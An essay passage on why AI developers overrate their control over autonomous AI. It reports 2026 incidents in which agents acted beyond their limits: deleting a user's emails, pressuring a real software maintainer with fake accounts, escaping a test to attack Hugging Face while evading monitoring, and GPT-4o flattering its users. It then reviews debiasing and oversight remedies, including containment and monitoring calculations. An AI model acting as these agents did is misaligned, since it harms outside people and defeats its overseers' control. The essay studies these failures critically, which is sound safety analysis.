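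People can also lose influence over decisions they think they are making themselves. In Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026), 50 professional analysts did a statistical analysis with Claude Code, which Anthropic had randomly assigned to favour one of several defensible options. The analysts chose the agent's option 86 per cent of the time. With two options and no influence from the agent, the figure would have been about 50 per cent. Following the agent may have done no harm here, since all the options were reasonable, but a company that relies on its experts' independent judgement would get less of it than it expects.

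Stopping an agent can also be harder than it looks. In February 2026 Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, asked an open-source agent to suggest emails to delete and to wait for approval. The same set-up had worked for weeks on a test inbox, but on Yue's much larger real inbox the agent began deleting messages. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) reports that Yue couldn't stop it by phone and had to run to the computer. Yue was better placed than most people to expect such a failure, but R, the time needed to reverse the decision, was still longer than the agent needed to do damage.

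### Security tests that reached real people

Some of the most serious failures of 2026 happened before or outside any public release. In July the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested several models on a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left internet access on and switched off the developers' safeguards against hacking. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) reports that AISI reviewed 122 attempts at one exercise and found ten in which an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), its Mythos 5 model did this in nine of its 43 attempts, which leaves one case among the other models' 79 attempts.

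In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and used fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it. AISI (2026) found that it caused no real-world harm. But that was partly because the project did not accept the code, and neither AISI nor Anthropic controlled that decision.

AISI then tested how much difference clearer information would have made. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) replayed the incident in a simulation, with up to 16 pieces of information added to the model's notes. These suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. Mythos 5 continued the attack in every observed run, although when asked directly, it usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was not allowed. Adding an explicit instruction not to attack reduced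 the attacks to 3 in 25 runs. With so few runs, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3 to 31 per cent.

A developer that tests its model mainly by asking it questions could therefore overestimate its control over what the model does during a long task. Five of the other models that Järviniemi and colleagues tested also attacked in situations where they said attacking would do harm. The newer Opus 5.5 did better, though perhaps partly because it more often recognised that it might be in a test.

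The attack on Hugging Face the same month also began as a security test. *Whoever Defines the Reward Defines the Intelligence* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how OpenAI relaxed some restrictions to find out what its models could do and relied on the test being isolated. *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) quotes OpenAI's statement that safeguards were "intentionally not enabled". OpenAI's own report showed that its monitoring had failed to flag the agents' activity. The agents had also been passing notes to one another for months, so the delay in noticing mattered much more here than the time needed to stop them.

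Anthropic's models also ran without the monitoring it uses on public versions when they hacked three companies in its own tests. Alan Chan of the think tank GovAI told reporters that models inside AI companies often run without such safeguards, and that this was "potentially a factor in some of the recent incidents". Chan also suspects that companies' published safety tests don't represent the conditions in which the models run.

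It makes sense to switch safeguards off in these tests, because they would hide the dangerous abilities the tests are meant to measure. But containment then depends on the isolation alone. Suppose a safeguard and the isolation each fail in 1 per cent of tests, independently of each other. With both in place, a model would get out in one test in 10,000. Switching the safeguard off raises the risk a hundredfold, to one in 100, even though the isolation is as good as before.

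AISI relied on its set-up much as the companies did, although it has no competitors and sells no product. This suggests that incentives and competition don't explain everything. AISI and the companies may still have misjudged the models rather than their own influence.

All three organisations could change the settings afterwards. AISI no longer allows internet access by default, and it has improved its monitoring. In September OpenAI disclosed another escape and paused training again, so whatever it had changed after the Hugging Face attack was not enough.

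### Withdrawing a product

OpenAI and Waymo have both reduced deployment breadth quickly. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, and users soon complained that it flattered them and agreed with almost anything. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April and finished about a day later. D was about three days and R about one, so the correction was much faster than in the Hugging Face case, but still slow enough for the update to reach a large share of several hundred million users.

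*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that OpenAI's standard tests had looked good and that people in a small trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers felt that something was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for flattery and went ahead with the release. It had also added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People probably give more thumbs-up to answers that agree with them, so agreement could spread as Soubki's equation describes, even though OpenAI only wanted answers that people found useful.

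Withdrawing a three-day-old update was relatively easy because OpenAI still had the previous version and nobody had come to rely on the new one. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 that August, many users who were attached to the old model protested, and OpenAI restored it for paying customers within days.

In November 2026 California barred Waymo's driverless taxis from freeways after several drove into a construction closure and one tried to get round highway patrol cars. Waymo then paused freeway rides across the country but kept operating on city streets. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (November 2026) reports these restrictions and Waymo's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles, in which its cars were in 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers.

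An excellent average can hide a problem in one setting. Suppose that 5 per cent of Waymo's miles were on freeways, that human drivers crash equally often per mile everywhere, and that on freeways Waymo's cars were no safer than human drivers. Its cars could still have 82 per cent fewer crashes overall if they had about 86 per cent fewer in cities. Waymo says that the freeway incidents caused no crashes or injuries, so they don't prove that its cars are dangerous there, but the average can't rule that out.

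Waymo could reverse its expansion easily because it owns the cars, knows where they are and can keep them off one type of road. Passengers can also take another taxi. A developer that has published its model for anyone to download has none of these advantages. Even for Waymo, this was the second such pause of the year, and California acted first.

### The deployments that went well

These cases attract attention because something went wrong. Millions of other sessions and launches presumably passed without trouble, but nobody has counted them. AISI's figure of 10 attempts out of 122 is unusual in including uneventful cases, but it comes from a single exercise with safeguards off, so the rate does not apply to ordinary use. A rising number of incidents may only mean that there are more agents. If agents do ten times as much work and cause three times as many incidents, the number of incidents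 per task has fallen.

An accident also does not prove that anybody underestimated the risk. A developer that puts the chance of a serious incident at 5 per cent for each of twenty launches should expect one. Suppose a critic puts the chance at 30 per cent. An incident is six times as likely if the critic is right, so one incident is fairly strong evidence for the critic's estimate. A launch without an incident is 0.95/0.70, or about 1.36, times as likely if the developer is right. Six such launches therefore slightly outweigh one incident, and anybody who hears only about the incident will side with the critic too readily.

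This comparison requires a probability from before the event, and no company appears to have published one for any of these incidents. OpenAI did give a more general warning four months before the Hugging Face attack. It reported that its models increasingly reasoned about how people might monitor them, which it described as a prerequisite for evading monitoring, and it found this reasoning in about 0.01 per cent of a sample of internal coding conversations. But OpenAI did not estimate how likely an escape was, so the attack doesn't show whether it misjudged the risk. The testers' doubts about GPT-4o are better evidence, because OpenAI had a specific warning and gave it less weight than its other results. Even so, it may have received similar warnings about many updates that turned out fine.

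Most of this record also comes from the companies. They decide what to investigate and, to a large extent, what to publish. A company that reports its failures in detail may look worse than one that keeps quiet. Outside testing also depends partly on the companies' cooperation. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) reports that Anthropic released the model in September without giving it to AISI, something it had not done before.

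Anthropic let researchers from Stanford, Oxford and METR study about 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026. Anthropic says it could review their work only for accuracy, users' privacy, confidential information and material that might help people misuse its models. The sample includes ordinary conversations as well as bad ones, so researchers can use it to estimate how often things go wrong. But it covers only Claude.ai and Claude Code, and the year's most serious incidents happened in security tests.

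## Tests of training and forecasting methods that reduce overconfidence

If AI developers overrate their control over the results of scaling AI autonomy, improving their judgement might make them more careful. Psychologists call methods for reducing systematic errors of judgement *debiasing*. A useful method should change what people do as well as what they say, and the change should last until they face a real decision. The trials below tested school pupils, students, paid volunteers and small-business owners. None tested AI developers deciding whether to release a system, so the trials show which methods are worth trying, but not how well those methods would work at an AI company.

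### Comparing acting with not acting

One kind of training targets the illusion of control by teaching people to ask what would have happened if they had done nothing. Barberia, Blanco and colleagues (2013), in *Implementation and Assessment of an Intervention to Debias Adolescents against Causal Illusions*, tried it on teenagers at a summer camp in a workshop of about 80 minutes. The instructors attached a bar of ordinary ferrite to each teenager's wrist, falsely said that it improved physical and mental abilities, and had everyone solve mazes while wearing it. The teenagers then did physical exercises, always without the bar first, so practice alone could explain any improvement. Afterward, the instructors explained why neither test was fair and admitted that the bar did nothing.

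Barberia and colleagues measured the workshop's effect by having the teenagers play doctors on a computer. For each of 40 patients, they decided whether to give an invented drug. Three quarters of patients recovered whether or not they got it, so the correct effectiveness rating was 0. A random half of the teenagers played before the workshop and the rest after it, and 60 people's results were usable. Those who played before it gave the drug to 75 per cent of patients and rated its effectiveness at 62 out of 100. Those who played after it gave the drug to 56 per cent and rated it at 31, still well above the correct rating. Both groups rated a second drug, which did work, at about 70, so the workshop had not simply made them rate every drug lower.

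*A short educational intervention diminishes causal illusions and specific paranormal beliefs* notes that its test closely resembled the lesson, which makes it doubtful that the learning would carry over to other problems. Martínez, Matute and colleagues (2024) partly addressed this doubt in *A large-scale study and six-month follow-up of an intervention*, a trial of 1,668 pupils in 40 Spanish schools. They randomly assigned whole classes to either the training or a workshop on astronomy and space travel. Immediately afterwards, trained pupils rated a useless drug 0.48 standard deviations lower than the other pupils did, and gave it to 53 per cent of patients, compared with 66 per cent in the other group.

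Six months later, 348 pupils did a new version of the task, about injections that might make evil aliens harmless. The difference in ratings was 0.27 standard deviations, about half the original effect. Trained pupils used the useless injection in 60 per cent of trials, compared with 66 per cent for the others, and the difference in behaviour had shrunk from 13 points to 5. According to *Individual differences in the evolution of causal illusions*, similar training also worked with undergraduates, even in tasks where they could only watch.

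The pupils' job was to find out whether the drug worked, and no real patient suffered if they withheld it. A developer, however, mostly wants its launches to go well, and Matute found that people who want an outcome tend to act at every opportunity. Training might show developers why they need to test with their safety filter off as well as on.

### Considering the opposite

In 1984 the psychologists Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston gave students with strong views on the death penalty two studies of whether it deters murder, one on each side. In such cases people usually find the study they agree with more convincing and become surer of their view. The students still did this when asked to be as fair as possible, but not when asked at each step whether they would have judged the study the same way if it had found the opposite. In a second experiment, considering the opposite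 also led students to choose less one-sided questions when testing a guess about someone's personality. Both experiments measured the effect immediately, so they don't show whether it lasts.

In a 1980 experiment by Asher Koriat, Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff, people who wrote down a reason why their answer to a general-knowledge question might be wrong became more realistic about their chance of being right. Writing down a reason in favour of their answer did not help.

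A release team could ask the same question about its own tests. Before releasing the flattering version of GPT-4o, OpenAI could have asked whether it would also have discounted its expert testers' opinions if they had liked the model and the standard tests had looked bad. Asking this takes almost no effort, but it only helps people weigh the evidence they already have.

### Training by game or video

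*Debiasing Decisions* (Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues, 2015) compared two ways of teaching people about biases. One was a 30-minute video that described three biases and how to avoid them. The other was a detective game, lasting about an hour, in which players made decisions that tended to bring out the same biases, learned how biased they had been, and practised. The two experiments covered different biases, and 243 people finished the laboratory session in the first and 238 in the second.

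Scores on tests of bias fell by 46 and 32 per cent after the games, and by 19 and 26 per cent after the videos. Two or three months later, they were still 35 and 24 per cent lower for the games and about 20 per cent lower for the videos. People who watched the videos were better at recognising the biases right afterwards, but people who played the games showed less bias. Explaining the illusion of control to AI developers in a talk might therefore do little to reduce it.

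Everyone in these experiments received some training, so part of the improvement may have come from practice with similar tests. The six biases did not include overconfidence or the illusion of control, and the scores came from questionnaires rather than real decisions.

In *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field*, Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019) studied a more realistic decision. They analysed the answers of 290 business students in Paris to a course exercise based on the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger. Each student played the head of a motor-racing team and had to decide whether to race on a cold day. One chart showed the temperatures at which the engine had failed, and another showed the temperatures of the races without a failure. The first chart alone is inconclusive, but the two together show that the engine is almost certain to fail in the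 cold.

Among students who had not yet played the game, 72.2 per cent chose to race, compared with 58.8 per cent of those who had played it an average of 18 days earlier. Nobody had told the students that the game and the exercise were connected. The training therefore seems to have carried over to a quite different problem, although most trained students still made the wrong choice.

Students were grouped by the training session they had signed up for, not at random. Those who trained early may have been more careful to begin with, and they scored slightly higher on a short reasoning test. But the difference remained after adjusting for these scores, and it was larger among students who played within three days before or after the exercise (48 per cent compared with 73 per cent).

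Trained students gave fewer arguments for racing than untrained students did (an average of 1.5 versus 2.1), but they didn't give significantly more arguments against it. The training may have made them less eager to argue for going ahead without making them much better at spotting the danger. A release review might therefore need someone whose job is to find evidence of danger that others have missed.

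### Feedback on forecasts

A forecaster is well calibrated if the events they call 70 per cent likely happen 70 per cent of the time. Calibration feedback means recording forecasts, grouping them by the stated probability, and showing the forecaster how often each group came true. Suppose a manager gives each of 40 launches a 95 per cent chance of passing without an incident, and six have incidents. Only 85 per cent of the launches passed, so the manager should be less confident next time.

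Good calibration in one subject does not necessarily carry over to others. Morewedge and colleagues mention that meteorologists, despite their good record of forecasting rain, are overconfident about general knowledge.

Welton Chang and colleagues reported in 2016 on a four-year forecasting tournament about world politics. Volunteers who received less than an hour of training in probability each year were 6 to 11 per cent more accurate than untrained ones. The training covered several techniques, so the result doesn't show how much each one helped.

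### The Utah entrepreneurs

*Why is Entrepreneurial Overconfidence (So) Persistent?* (Yang, Gaulin and Seegert, 2022) reports a test of how feedback affects people's forecasts of their own results. The study followed about 1,000 business owners in Utah for 13 months. The median business was seven years old and had two employees. Each month the owners reported their revenue and forecast how much it would grow over the next four weeks.

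The median owner who received no help overestimated growth by 5 percentage points a month. Over a year, errors of that size would compound to about 80 per cent. In businesses at least seven years old, the median error was still 4 points. The owners' ranges for future growth were also much too narrow.

The owners may have failed to learn partly because they forgot their mistakes. When Yang and colleagues asked them how far off their last forecast had been, the median answer was zero. The researchers therefore reminded a second group of its actual error every month, but this did not reduce overestimation. Yang and colleagues think these owners stayed confident by blaming outside events, even when the typical firm in their industry had beaten its own forecast. Such excuses were associated with much larger overestimates in this group, but not in the group without reminders. Part of this association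 may result from the measure itself, because it counts only owners who fell short of their forecasts, and the reminders ensured that those owners knew they had.

A third group received the reminders and a set of monthly questions that Yang and colleagues call scientific learning. The owners described an unusual idea behind their business, an obstacle to it, two plans for dealing with the obstacle, what would have to be true for each plan to work, and how they could test that. The next month, they reported whether they had run the test. The combination reduced their overprecision by about 15 per cent, but they overestimated growth by 2.3 points more than owners who received no help. The extra optimism was strongest at first and had mostly faded by the end of the year. Asking people what is special about their business may make them more hopeful about it.

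Yang and colleagues conclude that testing the ideas was the useful part. By their estimate, one standard deviation more testing, relative to theorising, cut overestimation by 2.25 points a month. But they randomised the whole set of questions, not its parts. Owners who received it wrote much more about their theories than about their tests, so receiving it lowered their score for testing relative to theorising. The statistical method divides the effect on forecasts by the effect on this score, which the published figures imply was about −1.03:

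2.325 / (−1.03) ≈ −2.25.

The apparent benefit of testing is therefore the harmful effect of the whole set of questions with its sign reversed. The same calculation makes testing seem to worsen overprecision, because the questions reduced it. Testing one's ideas may well help, but to find out, researchers would have to randomly assign some owners to test more.

The questions also seem to have changed how some owners acted. Profits rose among owners who wanted their business to grow, though almost entirely because of a few firms that were already very profitable. A method can therefore raise profits while making forecasts more optimistic, so an AI company shouldn't judge a debiasing method by its commercial results.

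The failure of the reminders is probably the most useful finding for AI developers. A company that keeps a record of its wrong forecasts may still blame each one on a user's mistake or an unusual test setup. It could make this harder by writing down before a launch which results would count against its safeguards.

### Pre-mortems

In a pre-mortem, a team imagines that its plan has already failed. Each person writes down reasons why, then the team compares the lists and changes the plan. The psychologist Gary Klein popularised the method in 2007. It lets people raise doubts without seeming disloyal, because everyone has been asked to.

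The third group in Utah did a very short version, in which the owners imagined each month that they had missed their growth target and gave the most likely reason. Yang and colleagues found no significant effect on overconfidence, but their estimate was too imprecise to rule out a large one. Each owner also answered a single question alone, which is quite different from a discussion among people who know different things about a plan.

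In a 2010 experiment by Beth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins, people reviewed a plan for dealing with a flu epidemic. A pre-mortem lowered their confidence in the plan more than listing pros and cons or criticising it did. Lower confidence is an improvement only if they were overconfident to begin with, and the experiment could not show whether the plan would have worked. A more informative test would give teams a mixture of good and bad plans and check whether a pre-mortem lowers confidence mainly in the bad ones.

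A pre-mortem could still be worthwhile if it turns up a problem the team can check. In the earlier example of the company that took on ten times as many agent actions without adding reviewers, someone might have written "the reviewers couldn't keep up". The team could then have worked out that 95 harmful actions a day would go uncaught.

### Reference-class forecasting

Reference-class forecasting starts from the results of similar past projects instead of the details of the current one. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman told a story about a team that was writing a school curriculum and expected to finish in about two years. When asked about similar teams, one member recalled that about 40 per cent had never finished and that the others had taken seven to ten years. The member had known these figures but had not thought of using them. The team carried on and took eight years.

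*Naive calibration* (Antler and Bachi, 2026) reports that the UK Department for Transport has used comparable cases to forecast the cost and duration of large projects, and that oil and gas companies use similar procedures. This suggests that organisations find the method practical, but it doesn't show that their forecasts become more accurate. Chang's training provides some evidence that the method helps with political forecasts, but looking for comparable cases was only one of several techniques it taught.

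Here is how it might work for an AI release, with invented numbers. A company wants to let its coding agent delete customers' files without approval, and needs the chance of a serious incident in the first 90 days. The product team's own estimate is 2 per cent. The company picks a reference class and takes its failure rate. It then adjusts for what is different this time, a new filter that it thinks will halve the odds of an incident. (The odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not.)

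| Reference class | Releases | With a serious incident | Failure rate | After halving the odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of the company's releases | 40 | 2 | 5% | 2.6% |
| Any company's releases that removed an approval step | 12 | 3 | 25% | 14.3% |
| The company's own releases that removed an approval step | 4 | 2 | 50% | 33.3% |

The answer ranges from 2.6 to 33.3 per cent, although the same two incidents at the company appear in every row. Someone who wants the release to go ahead can choose the first row and report that the method confirms the team's estimate. But that class is the least relevant, because it consists mostly of releases that gave the agent no new freedom. The third class is the most relevant but contains only four releases, and its record is compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 7 and 93 per cent. The second seems the best compromise. The company could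 keep people from picking the class that suits them by having someone outside the product team choose it before anyone sees the rates.

The adjustment can also reintroduce an illusion of control. If the team believes that the filter cuts the odds to a tenth, the second row gives 3.2 per cent instead of 14.3. An adjustment is also justified only to the extent that the filter is better than the safeguards in the earlier releases, since the failure rate of those releases already reflects their safeguards. The method is therefore most useful when the company has to justify the adjustment with a test.

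### How a correction can go wrong

A company might also look up how far off its past forecasts were and correct the next one by the same amount. Antler and Bachi show with a mathematical model that this correction can make the company too cautious, because its records usually include only the projects that went ahead.

*Naive Calibration* (Antler and Bachi, 2022), an earlier version of the paper, gives an example in which an entrepreneur can launch projects that cost 0.4 and bring in anything from 0 to 1, with every amount equally likely. The estimate of each project's revenue is exactly right with probability p and otherwise a random number from the same range. The estimates are correct on average over all projects.

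In an example with p = 0.5, the entrepreneur starts by launching every project with an estimate of at least 0.4. These projects have an average estimate of 0.7 but an average revenue of only 0.6, because many of the high estimates are errors. The entrepreneur concludes that estimates are 0.1 too high and raises the minimum to 0.5. Projects that meet the new minimum earn an average of 0.125 less than estimated, so the entrepreneur raises it to 0.525. The minimum eventually settles at about 0.533.

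A project with estimate s brings in 0.5s + 0.25 on average, so it is worth launching whenever s is at least 0.3. The entrepreneur mistakenly subtracts the same amount from every estimate, and so rejects every project with an estimate between 0.3 and 0.533, although these would make money on average. Low estimates should go up, and only high ones should come down.

Something similar could happen at an AI company that releases only the systems it forecasts to be safe. Those systems will tend to cause more incidents than forecast, even if the company's forecasts for all its systems are right on average. The company could avoid overcorrecting by also keeping its forecasts for cancelled releases and testing some of those systems in isolation. However, the model assumes that forecasts have no overall bias. If developers really are too optimistic, part of the correction is justified. Too much caution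 may also be better than too little when other people would bear the harm.

### Systems without a precedent

A project can be new in many ways and still fail for the same reasons as earlier ones, so developers can use a reference class even for an AI model unlike any released before. They could object that no such class exists, but Kahneman's team could have said the same about its curriculum. A new model may have unfamiliar abilities, but it often reaches customers through the same review process as earlier models, with similar filters and the same pressure to meet a launch date. Many earlier models were also the most capable of their time, so developers can compare a new one with past releases of record-breaking models.

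This reply is weaker if what is new also changes the failure rate. A filter's record against last year's models may be a poor guide to how it will perform against a model that is much better at evading filters. The developer can give recent releases more weight, but if the risk is rising quickly, even last month's rate could be too low.

The objection is strongest for catastrophes, because there are none to count. Ruling out even a 1 per cent risk would take about 300 safe releases, as noted earlier, and the models released so far may have been too weak to cause a catastrophe.

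A developer can also estimate the chance of an unprecedented event by splitting it into steps that have a record. Suppose an agent tries to leave its test environment in 10 per cent of tests, the isolation fails in 1 per cent of those attempts, and monitoring misses 20 per cent of escapes. Multiplying these gives a 0.02 per cent chance of an unnoticed escape per test. But an agent skilled enough to get through the isolation may also be good at avoiding monitoring. If monitoring misses every agent that gets out, the chance is 0.1 per cent, five times as high. Isolation and monitoring both failed when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, so a developer should not assume that such failures are independent.

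## Rules and outside checks that limit the decision-maker

A rule can work even if the decision-maker stays overconfident, whereas forecasting practice and pre-mortems only help if they improve that person's judgment of risk. Suppose a fund manager is certain that the fund's assets can't lose more than 3 per cent of their value, when they could easily lose 6. The manager sees no danger in leverage of 30 to 1, at which a 6 per cent loss would cost almost twice the fund's capital. If a regulator caps leverage at 10 to 1, a 6 per cent loss takes 60 per cent of the capital and the fund survives.

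Similar limits could apply to how freely AI agents act or how soon a company releases a model. Banks and their regulators have used such limits for much longer than AI companies have, so the best evidence comes from banking.

### Risk officers and limits on borrowing

A bank's risk officers can restrain its traders and lenders only if they have some power. Ellul and Yerramilli (2012; final version 2013) measured this power at American bank holding companies in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*. Their Risk Management Index combines facts such as whether the company has a chief risk officer, how that officer's pay compares with the chief executive's, and how experienced and active the board's risk committee is.

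Companies with a higher index before the financial crisis had fewer bad loans, a lower risk of extreme losses, and better profits and share returns during the crisis. Between 1995 and 2010, a higher index in one year was also associated with a lower risk of extreme losses and a higher return on assets in the next. In an earlier draft, Ellul and Yerramilli (2010) found that, among the 74 largest listed companies, those with a high index in 2006 held fewer of the privately issued mortgage securities that later lost so much value.

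However, strong risk officers were not assigned to banks at random. A cautious board might both appoint a powerful risk officer and avoid risky mortgages. If so, forcing a reckless bank to make the same appointment would achieve less. The title alone also does little. AIG had a chief risk officer, and Credit Suisse's risk department raised Archegos's limits after Archegos had exceeded them.

The evidence for limits on borrowing is cleaner. In 2010 American regulators capped leverage at 50 to 1 for individuals who trade major currencies through brokers. Rawley Heimer and Alp Simsek compared these traders with European ones, whom the cap did not cover. They reported in 2019 that the cap reduced trading by 23 per cent and the losses of high-leverage traders by 40 per cent. These traders lost less even though nobody had corrected their beliefs. The cap was easier to enforce because leverage is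 a single number that brokers could check before each trade.

Capital rules for banks are harder to apply because they usually require more capital for riskier assets, so someone has to decide how risky each asset is. *Risk and risk-based capital of U.S. bank holding companies* reports that the plain and risk-adjusted capital ratios both predicted how risky these companies were between 1997 and 2010. But a bank can improve its risk-adjusted ratio without becoming much safer. Many of the European banks that bought AIG's swaps did so to lower the capital that regulators required them to hold.

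### Whether safeguards invite more risk

People may respond to a safeguard by taking more risk, which economists call risk compensation. From the 1960s, American law required seat belts, padded dashboards and other safety features in new cars, and engineers expected them to save many lives. In 1975 Sam Peltzman estimated that these features had not reduced total road deaths, because drivers had more accidents and more pedestrians died. If that is right, the safeguards protected the people who took the extra risk and moved the harm to others.

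Later tests found less compensation, or none. In 2003 Alma Cohen and Liran Einav compared American states with different seat belt laws and found that wearing belts reduced deaths overall, though by less than the government had estimated, with no sign that people drove more dangerously. In a trial with Munich taxis, cars with anti-lock brakes, which let a driver keep steering while braking hard, had about as many accidents as cars without them. Drivers notice better brakes on every journey but notice a belt's protection only in a crash, so they have more opportunity to adjust to the brakes. The brakes also make drivers feel more in control, but two studies aren't enough to show that this explains the different results.

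Banks seem to offset part of a leverage limit's effect by taking more risk. Jonathan Acosta-Smith, Michael Grill and Jan Hannes Lang found that European banks facing a new leverage limit moved into somewhat riskier assets, but that the extra capital more than made up for the added risk.

The arithmetic is simple. If a safeguard prevents a share r of the harm from each action and activity grows by a factor k, total harm becomes

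k(1 − r)

times what it was. A filter that prevents half the harm still helps if activity less than doubles. Now suppose that a developer believes the filter prevents 90 per cent of the harm and therefore expands tenfold, expecting total harm to stay the same. If the filter really prevents only 50 per cent, total harm rises fivefold. The developer would have done less damage with no filter and no expansion.

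Safety frameworks explicitly allow this trade by letting a developer release a stronger model after improving its safeguards. That is reasonable if someone measures r properly, but the people who want the release have a motive to overestimate r.

### Promises that developers make to themselves

How well a check restrains an AI developer depends on who decides, what triggers the check, whether the developer can waive it, and whether it has changed any decisions. The table shows the first three for the main measures in use.

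| Measure | Who decides | Trigger | Can the developer waive it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | The developer | A level of capability, which the developer assesses | Yes, by revising the policy |
| Outside testing | Usually the developer, after hearing the testers | A planned release | Yes, where testing is voluntary |
| Evaluators inside the company | The developer, with evaluators watching | None, since they are always there | Yes, by limiting their access |
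| Incident reporting | The developer at first, then a regulator | A serious incident | Not where the law requires it |
| Liability | A court | Harm, followed by a lawsuit | No |

Anthropic published the first safety framework in September 2023. Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that have followed (*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*). Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) contained a public commitment not to train or deploy models that could cause a catastrophe unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Anthropic dropped this commitment in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026.

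Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains the change as a collective action problem. If one developer paused and the others did not, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

Anthropic kept its existing protections but weakened its promises about future ones. For instance, it now recommends, rather than promises, security strong enough to stop a foreign state from stealing a model, and it addresses that recommendation to the whole industry. It also added a Risk Report every three to six months, in which it must explain why it is going ahead, and a list of public goals for safety that it calls "not hard commitments".

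The old promise was weaker than it looked, because Williams and Freund point to a footnote that let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival passed one of its thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Yet a commenter in the online discussion *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalls Anthropic employees saying more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company in advance. OpenAI added a similar exception to its framework in April 2025, saying it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

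Williams and Freund at first viewed version 3.0 rather negatively but came to think it was better to admit the constraints than to leave in place a promise nobody would keep. They also report Anthropic's argument that the old policy discouraged honesty, because admitting that a model had crossed a threshold could force the company to pause. Both points are fair, but they also show why a developer's own framework is a poor remedy for overconfidence, since the same people assess the model, judge the safeguards and can rewrite the rule.

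Frameworks have still changed some decisions. In May 2025 Anthropic put stronger protections on Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model had reached a threshold for helping people make weapons. However, no company appears to have stopped training because its framework required it. Anthropic's longest announced delay came nine months after it dropped its promise to pause, so its leaders' opinion at the time seems to have mattered more than the written commitment.

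The Risk Reports may be more useful as evidence. If Anthropic reported a high risk and went ahead, it would be knowingly accepting that risk, and outsiders could later compare its estimate with what happened. But Anthropic writes the reports and decides what to remove from them, and independent review is required only in narrow circumstances.

### Testers, auditors and evaluators from outside

Outsiders can help only if the developer has to act on what they say. The UK AI Security Institute could not require testing of Mythos 5.1, whereas American officials could force OpenAI to delay a release.

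In September 2026 six companies signed a White House accord that calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators. President Trump called it "morally binding" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). In December each company agreed to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). Each also agreed to have minimum standards for those controls by 31 January 2027, and to aim for an independent board committee to meet by the same day.

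The controls are meant to keep models from accessing computer systems in unexpected ways, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. That is roughly what went wrong at Hugging Face. But the pledges are voluntary, and Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

An audit's reliability also depends on who chooses and pays the auditor. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories had long hired their own pollution auditors, who often reported readings just below the legal limit. In an experiment reported in 2013, Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan randomly assigned auditors to some factories, paid them from a central fund, and had other inspectors sometimes check their readings. They found that these auditors were 80 per cent less likely to pass a reading that was over the limit, and that the factories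 polluted less. An AI company that picks its own auditor has the arrangement that worked badly in Gujarat, although a model's safety is much harder to measure than pollution.

Evaluators who work inside a company can see decisions before they are final. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*, reports that Anthropic opened its safety practices to such evaluators in September. The model for this is bank supervision. American supervisors spend extra time on the largest banks in each district, even when similar banks elsewhere get less attention. Beverly Hirtle, Anna Kovner and Matthew Plosser (2020) used this difference to compare similar banks, and found that those that got more attention had less risky loans and more stable results, and were no less profitable.

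Unlike bank supervisors, who have legal powers, Anthropic's evaluators work there by invitation. Anthropic could keep much of METR's best evidence from the public. People who work inside a firm may also start to think like its staff. A 2009 review of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York by David Beim, a finance professor, found that its supervisors had been too deferential to the banks they watched.

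### Incident reports and liability

California requires large AI developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. These reports could help other developers notice the same problems sooner. They would also supply comparable cases for reference-class forecasting, which no company has enough of on its own. It is too early to know whether reporting changes what AI companies do.

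Liability makes a developer pay for harm to others, which helps if the problem is incentives. It helps less if the problem is overconfidence, because the developer still uses its own estimate of the risk. Suppose a release has a 10 per cent chance of causing $10 billion in damage, and the developer is liable for all of it. The expected cost is $1 billion, so a safeguard that removes the risk for $500 million is worth buying. A developer that puts the chance at 1 per cent expects to pay only $100 million and won't buy the safeguard.

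Compulsory insurance could fix this, because an insurer that accepted the 10 per cent figure would charge about $1 billion for cover without the safeguard, whatever the developer thought. But insurers have no record of AI catastrophes to base a price on, and no company could pay for the worst ones.

Liability can also change decisions without making anyone safer. American soldiers on active duty could not sue military hospitals for malpractice, while other patients could. In 2019 Michael Frakes and Jonathan Gruber found that the hospitals gave patients who couldn't sue care that was about 5 per cent less intensive, with no measurable harm to their health. The threat of lawsuits had apparently led doctors to treat other patients more intensively without measurable benefit.

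### Amodei's speed limit

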